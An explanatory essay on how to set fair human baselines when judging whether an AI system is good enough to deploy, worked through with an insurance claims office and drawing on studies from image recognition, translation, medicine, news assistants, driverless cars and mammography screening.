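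*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes a study by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues that measured human accuracy on 1,000 images and had five experts review the answers of people and models. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of five trained people.

Re-measurement also improved the models' results, because many of their "errors" were mistakes in the answer key. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had people review the models' supposed mistakes, and they judged a significant fraction of them correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used expert reviewers and estimated that the share of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set was closer to 20% than to its first estimate of 6%.

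*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds the same problem in newer, harder test sets. Its human check again relies on one annotator, but this time the researchers measured that person's error rate on images with known answers and corrected for it. They also used AI judges to estimate the share of wrong labels, with the formula

share wrong = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here *q* is the share of labels the judges flag, TPR is the share of wrong labels they catch, and FPR is the share of good labels they flag by mistake. If the judges err equally often in both directions, this formula is the same as the claims office's correction for its senior staff's mistakes. For most of the sources of the ImageNet-Hard test set, the estimated share of wrong labels was 39%, with a range from 30% to 49%. For another set, the judges caught only one of 14 wrong labels, and the estimate could have been from 16% to 70%.

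In October 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their speech recognition system had matched people on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The system got 5.9% of words wrong, the same as professional transcribers. In 2017 IBM researchers had three transcribers work on the same recordings, and the best of them got 5.1% wrong after a colleague checked the work. On a second set of calls, between friends and relatives, Microsoft measured a human error rate of about 11% and IBM measured 6.8%. A company that would hire one ordinary transcriber should not use IBM's best-of-three figure as its baseline, but Microsoft's may have been too weak. Microsoft's own system reached 5.1% on Switchboard later in 2017.

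In March 2018 Microsoft claimed that its system matched human translators at translating news from Chinese into English, based on ratings from people who scored one sentence at a time. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the same translations. Judging accuracy sentence by sentence, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%. When they saw whole documents, they preferred the human by 52% to 37%, because a sentence that reads well alone may not fit the one before it. Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them easier to translate back.

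AI has improved on all three tasks since researchers made these claims. Models have passed the old human figures on ImageNet and Switchboard, though wrong labels make the remaining ImageNet differences hard to interpret. On the broader task of answering questions about images, most of the models Kang and colleagues tested still did worse than people with unlimited time. Current language models can translate a whole document at once, and they probably match many professional translators on ordinary text in widely used languages. A firm that needs contracts translated from a less common language would still have to test a model on that work.

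### AI judged without a human error rate

The opposite mistake is to declare an AI unfit because it makes an alarming number of errors, without checking how often people make the same errors. This mistake gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like caution.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard written cases. The models did worst at listing possible diagnoses and better at final diagnosis and treatment. According to the medical news service epocrates, the researchers concluded that off-the-shelf models lack "the intelligence required for safe deployment". The published summary of findings compares the models with one another and gives no score for physicians.

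Without a physician score on the same cases, that conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Doctors also struggle to diagnose from limited information. In the Boston study, two senior physicians listed the right diagnosis for only 50% and 55% of patients at triage. Physicians scored 34% on the management cases and 20% on SDBench, and an AI with those scores would have looked unfit for almost any use. Rao and colleagues' cases may be much easier, and if most doctors would get nearly all of them right, the models' failures are as worrying as they sound. Having some doctors take the test would show whether that is so. A hospital can also set an absolute limit on some errors, such as sending home a patient with a heart attack, but it should then hold its doctors to the same limit.

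*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* handles this better. Its AI agent matched the diagnosis recorded at discharge in 88.9% of 574 cases, but in only 72.4% of pneumonia cases. The lower figure is hard to judge on its own because, as the researchers recognised, a recorded diagnosis can misrepresent performance. They therefore also had two groups of physicians work through 311 cases each. One group had four fully qualified specialists, and the other had two senior physicians and four still in training, a mix typical of German emergency departments. A hospital could choose the group closest to its own staff, since whether the AI matches or beats physicians can depend on their expertise, as it did in Takita and colleagues' review.

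The same fault occurs outside medicine. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported that journalists had marked about 3,000 answers AI assistants gave to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The journalists did not mark human answers to the same questions, though human news reporting also contains many mistakes. In 2005 Scott Maier asked people named in stories from 14 American newspapers to check them, and they found errors in 61%. He later found that newspapers corrected fewer than 2% of the stories with factual errors, so a count of published corrections would have missed nearly all of them, much as the claims office's complaints log misses most of the office's errors.

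Maier's 61% includes small slips such as misspelt names, whereas the 45% for assistants covers only significant problems, so the assistants may well be worse than the journalists. A fair test would give a journalist and an assistant the same questions, then have someone mark both sets of answers without knowing which was which. Waymo's comparison with human drivers shows that this kind of work is possible even when the human errors are hard to count.

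### Two studies on the managers' desk

The seller's study might report that its AI beat "claims professionals" by 12 points, while the union's study might report that an AI at another insurer got 9% of claims wrong.

The managers should ask the seller who the professionals were. If the professionals were temporary workers who had never seen the policy wording, the 12 points measure little more than their lack of training. If they were experienced handlers using their usual software, the managers should ask how many took part and whether the markers knew which decisions came from the AI.

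The union's figure needs the same scrutiny. The AI's 9% error rate at the other insurer can't be compared directly with the 8% that the office's own handlers get wrong by the senior staff's marking, because the other insurer may handle harder claims or mark more strictly. Its handlers might have got 12% wrong on the same files, so the managers should ask for their error rate. If nobody measured it, the managers can still use the study to learn what kinds of mistake the AI made, and add claims of those kinds to their own test.

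## Deciding whether the AI is good enough to deploy

The claims office has to decide on its own figures, whatever the outside studies found. After correction for the senior staff's mistakes, the handlers get 5.3% of claims wrong and the AI gets 4.3% wrong. The gap is 1.06 percentage points before rounding, or about 1,060 fewer wrong decisions a year with the AI. But the confidence interval from the paired comparison, corrected in the same way, runs from about 900 more wrong decisions a year to 3,000 fewer. Statistics can't settle whether to buy the AI on that evidence, because the choice depends on how large a risk of doing worse the managers would accept and what they want in return.

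### Writing the rule before seeing the result

The comparator is not the only choice that managers can bend once they know the results. In the uncorrected comparison, the AI passes a 1-point margin if the twenty handlers are the whole staff and fails it if they are a sample. The managers should therefore write down in advance:

- the comparator, the claims in the test and the handlers the result has to cover
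- the non-inferiority margin
- how much worse it is to refuse a valid claim than to pay an invalid one
- the harms that will veto deployment, whatever the overall error rate
- what they will do if the result is inconclusive

They should also publish the rule, at least to the staff and the seller, so that people can object if someone quietly changes it.

The margin depends on what the office gains from the AI. If the AI were no cheaper or faster than the staff, there would be no reason to accept any shortfall. Suppose it would save £400,000 a year, and the managers put the average cost of a wrong decision at £250 in money, time and distress. The saving would equal the cost of 1,600 extra errors a year, or 1.6 points. The margin should be well below that, since the insurer keeps the savings while customers bear much of the harm from the errors. A margin of 1 point allows at most 1,000 extra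 errors a year.

Some studies set the margin as a proportion of the human error rate instead. A 20% margin would be 1.6 points using the handlers' uncorrected error rate of 8%, but 0.4 points using the 2% from the complaints log. A human baseline that is too weak therefore raises the error rate the AI has to match and also widens the margin by which it can fall short.

Vetoes cover harms that may not show up in an average. The staff refuse 20 valid claims per 1,000, so the managers might rule out any system that refuses more than 25, or one that refuses more valid claims from customers who write poor English. The AI refused 35 valid claims in the re-check, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It would therefore be vetoed even though it would pass the overall margin.

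### The argument for deploying at the average

Once an AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, delaying its deployment leads to more mistakes. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, proposed letting driverless cars onto the roads once they were safer than the average human driver.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, then estimated how waiting for better cars would affect American road deaths. They modelled 500 scenarios, which varied how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve, among other things. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these scenarios.

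| | Launch when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Launch year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Almost perfect |
| Time until driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 scenarios. One reason is that the cars in the model improve as they drive more miles, so an early launch makes them safer sooner. In the first scenario, they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before any would have gone on sale under the cautious policy.

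That part of the argument does not apply to the claims office. The seller will probably improve its AI whether or not this office buys it, so the only harm from waiting is the errors made in the meantime. On the best estimate, a six-month delay would lead to about 530 more wrong decisions. At the unfavourable end of the interval, it would prevent about 450. The delay is worth accepting if the office uses it to test the AI properly.

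Kalra and Groves's scenarios also assume that somebody knows how safe the cars are. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car was safer than a human driver. The claims office has the same problem. The AI's lead of an eighth over the staff is close to RAND's 10%, and 1,000 claims were too few to confirm that lead.

Kalra said the best point to launch was probably somewhere between average and nearly perfect, because a crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry and cost more lives than waiting. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said this had not influenced the report.

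### The arguments for a higher bar

People who want an AI to be clearly better than its human comparator often point to public opinion. For *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 1,745 Americans and asked 873 of them how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be for them to ride in it. Only 11% would accept one that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason was that they thought highly of their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

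People also held a machine to a higher safety standard than a person. In an experiment with 1,925 online participants, they wanted, on average, a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The researchers told half of them that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants rated themselves lower and became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands of the car did not change significantly.

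These answers were about hypothetical rides, and Shariff and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when real cars arrive. Their explanation also fits claims handling less well than driving. A very careful driver may be right to refuse a car that is only slightly safer than average, because she would be safer driving herself. A customer can't choose the best claims handler, so the average handler is a fair comparison for her.

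The insurer could still lose customers who distrust machines. Letting people ask for a human decision would address that with less harm than setting a stricter standard for the AI. If the managers insisted on an AI that halved the staff's errors, they would reject this one and, on the best estimate, accept about 1,060 avoidable errors a year until a better one was available. They should also be careful about what they promise. Shariff and colleagues cite research in which people awarded larger damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator, because the alarm was supposed to protect them.

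A stronger argument for caution is that an AI repeats the same flaw in every case that triggers it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual doctors had not noticed because each saw the alerts one patient at a time.

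A thousand identical errors do not necessarily harm more people than a thousand different ones, and the error rate counts both. The danger with identical errors is that a test can miss the flaw behind them. Suppose the AI misreads a clause that matters in one claim in 500. It would make 200 wrong decisions a year, but a random sample of 1,000 claims would have about a one in seven chance of including none of them. A handler with the same misunderstanding would get about ten claims a year wrong. Once the office finds the AI's flaw, though, it can fix it in one place and search for every customer affected. This is more a reason to release the AI gradually and keep checking it than to demand a lower average error rate.

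Responsibility is also harder to assign when an AI makes the mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* contrasts a doctor, who is personally accountable, with an AI whose developer, buyer and user may share the blame. It cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The problem is smaller for the insurer, which owes its customer the money whether a person or the AI made the decision. The managers should still name someone to answer for the AI's decisions, and agree with the seller in the contract who pays for a flaw in the model.

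A non-inferiority margin is reasonable for the claims office, since customers can appeal and the insurer can repay them. The case for requiring clear superiority is stronger when a mistake is irreversible or the person harmed may never learn of it. British law requires automated vehicles to drive better than the average human for a similar reason.

### Comparing the whole process

The office could also use the AI and its staff together. Since the AI's main fault is refusing valid claims, it could pay claims on its own and send every refusal to a handler. The managers should then compare the current process with the whole new process, including the handler.

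Suppose the AI refuses 155 of the 1,000 re-checked claims, 35 of them wrongly, and the reviewer mistakenly overturns 12 of the 120 correct refusals. The result depends on how many of the 35 wrongful refusals the reviewer catches. As before, the harm score counts a wrongful refusal as three wrongful payments.

| Process | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid | All errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
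| Staff | 20 | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| AI alone | 35 | 35 | 70 | 140 |
| AI, with a reviewer who catches 60% | 14 | 47 | 61 | 89 |
| AI, with a reviewer who catches 20% | 28 | 47 | 75 | 131 |

The new process does less harm than the staff only if the reviewer catches at least 11 of the 35. With a weaker reviewer, it makes fewer errors than the staff but does more harm, and the veto on refusals still applies.

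The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs (BMJ Future Health, 2026), but reviewers often miss the AI's mistakes. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then cut its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

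Having physicians form their own opinion before they saw the AI's answer, an often-suggested remedy, did not help. In the last stage, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The test covered one skill in a laboratory, 38% of participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and pictures in the last stage, which may have made that stage harder in any case.

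*Augmentation or erosion?* describes earlier experiments that found the same weakness. When a supposed AI gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, the share rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product's would be. In another small study, British breast-screening readers found 71% of certain cancers on their own but 39% when they worked with an AI that had missed them. Reviewers can be misled when an AI misses a problem as well as when it gives wrong advice, so the office should also check some of the claims that its AI pays.

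Reviewers also differ in ability. A face recognition study published in February 2026 gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test and compared their judgments with those of six algorithms. *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (CU Boulder Today, 2026) reports that ability varied widely and that the people who scored highest agreed most with the algorithms. David Dobolyi, the lead author, said that an average reviewer may be no better than the system being reviewed, and that organisations should measure each reviewer's ability. The researchers measured agreement with the algorithms, not how many false matches people would catch in police work, so the study cannot give a reviewer's error rate.

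Neely suggests slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The claims office could plant 100 wrongful refusals in the queue over several months. If a reviewer caught 60, her true catch rate would be between about 50% and 70%, well above the roughly one-third that the process needs.

She would also need enough time. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists four conditions for useful review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The AI would refuse about 15,500 claims a year, or 62 each working day. One full-time reviewer would have about seven minutes for each, compared with the 12 minutes a handler normally has.

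### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example of comparing whole processes is MASAI, a trial of AI in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the existing service, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to one that used AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

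The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They make a good reference standard because they do not depend on how the AI or the radiologists read the images. The researchers set a 20% non-inferiority margin, so the AI process would fail if the data were compatible with an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than in the comparison group.

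Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures for cancers found and workload come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
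| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just under 1.20, the margin the AI process had to meet. The AI process also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

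AusDoc's headline goes further than this. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and such a small difference could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial shows that the AI process is probably not much worse on this outcome, and that it needs far less of the radiologists' time.

The extra cancers found at screening also do not settle whether the AI is good enough to deploy. The AI process found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been found then, and others might never have done any harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It also tested one AI system against two radiologists, so a country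 where one radiologist reads each mammogram would need its own comparison.

### Releasing the AI in stages

Running the old and new processes side by side gives the strongest human baseline. Both processes get the same kinds of claim in the same weeks, and staff work under ordinary pressure with their usual tools. The MASAI trial did this with patients, and its researchers checked safety after the first 80,033 women, before they had the final results.

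The claims office could begin by having the AI decide every new claim without acting on its decisions. Handlers would decide the same claims as usual, without seeing the AI's answers, and senior staff would mark a random sample of both sets of decisions. This puts no customer at risk, but it can't test the reviewer, who has nothing to review until the AI's refusals take effect.

The office could then send a random 10% of claims through the AI and its reviewer. If the new process gets 7% wrong and the staff get 8% wrong, senior staff would need to mark about 2,700 claims from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the new process meets the 1-point margin. This ignores differences between handlers. The new process would decide that many claims in about 14 weeks. If it were 3 points worse than the staff, it would make about 80 extra wrong decisions in that time, compared with 3,000 in a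 year of full use. The office should agree beforehand what result would stop the trial.

A local trial can also contradict good evidence from elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, by the Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials of software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. When Zhou's unit tried one of these systems for three months, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it. That trial was not randomised, but it measured the doctors who would have used the system.

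### When to measure again

A decision to deploy holds only for the AI, the claims and the staff that the office tested. When the seller updates the model, the office should compare the new version with the human baseline and not only with the previous version. If it accepted every update that was at most 1 percentage point worse than the last, five updates could raise the error rate from 7% to 12%. New products, a change in policy wording or a flood that brings in thousands of unusual claims are also reasons to test again.

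The staff's performance may change too, and AI may be a cause. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. Zhou cautions that the patients in the two periods differed and that the researchers may not have fully adjusted for this. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking.

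A Norwegian trial found no overall loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
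|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, and this was the only statistically significant change. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after the AI was removed than before they had it, and five did better, so the averages could hide real changes in individuals.

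The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any lost skill may return once doctors stop using the AI. Neither study settles whether years of use would cause a lasting loss of skill. But staff who spend most of the day with an AI may do worse without it, which matters if the system fails and they have to take over.

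Any loss of skill among the handlers also affects the human baseline. Suppose the office keeps a random 5% of claims for handlers to decide alone, which would preserve some of their skill and give the managers a fresh human error rate each year. If that rate rose from 8% to 10% while the AI's stayed at 7%, the AI's lead would triple, from one percentage point to three, without any improvement in the AI. The managers should therefore keep the original 8% on file and compare the AI with both figures. Otherwise, the loss of their staff's skill will look like a reason to rely on the AI even more.
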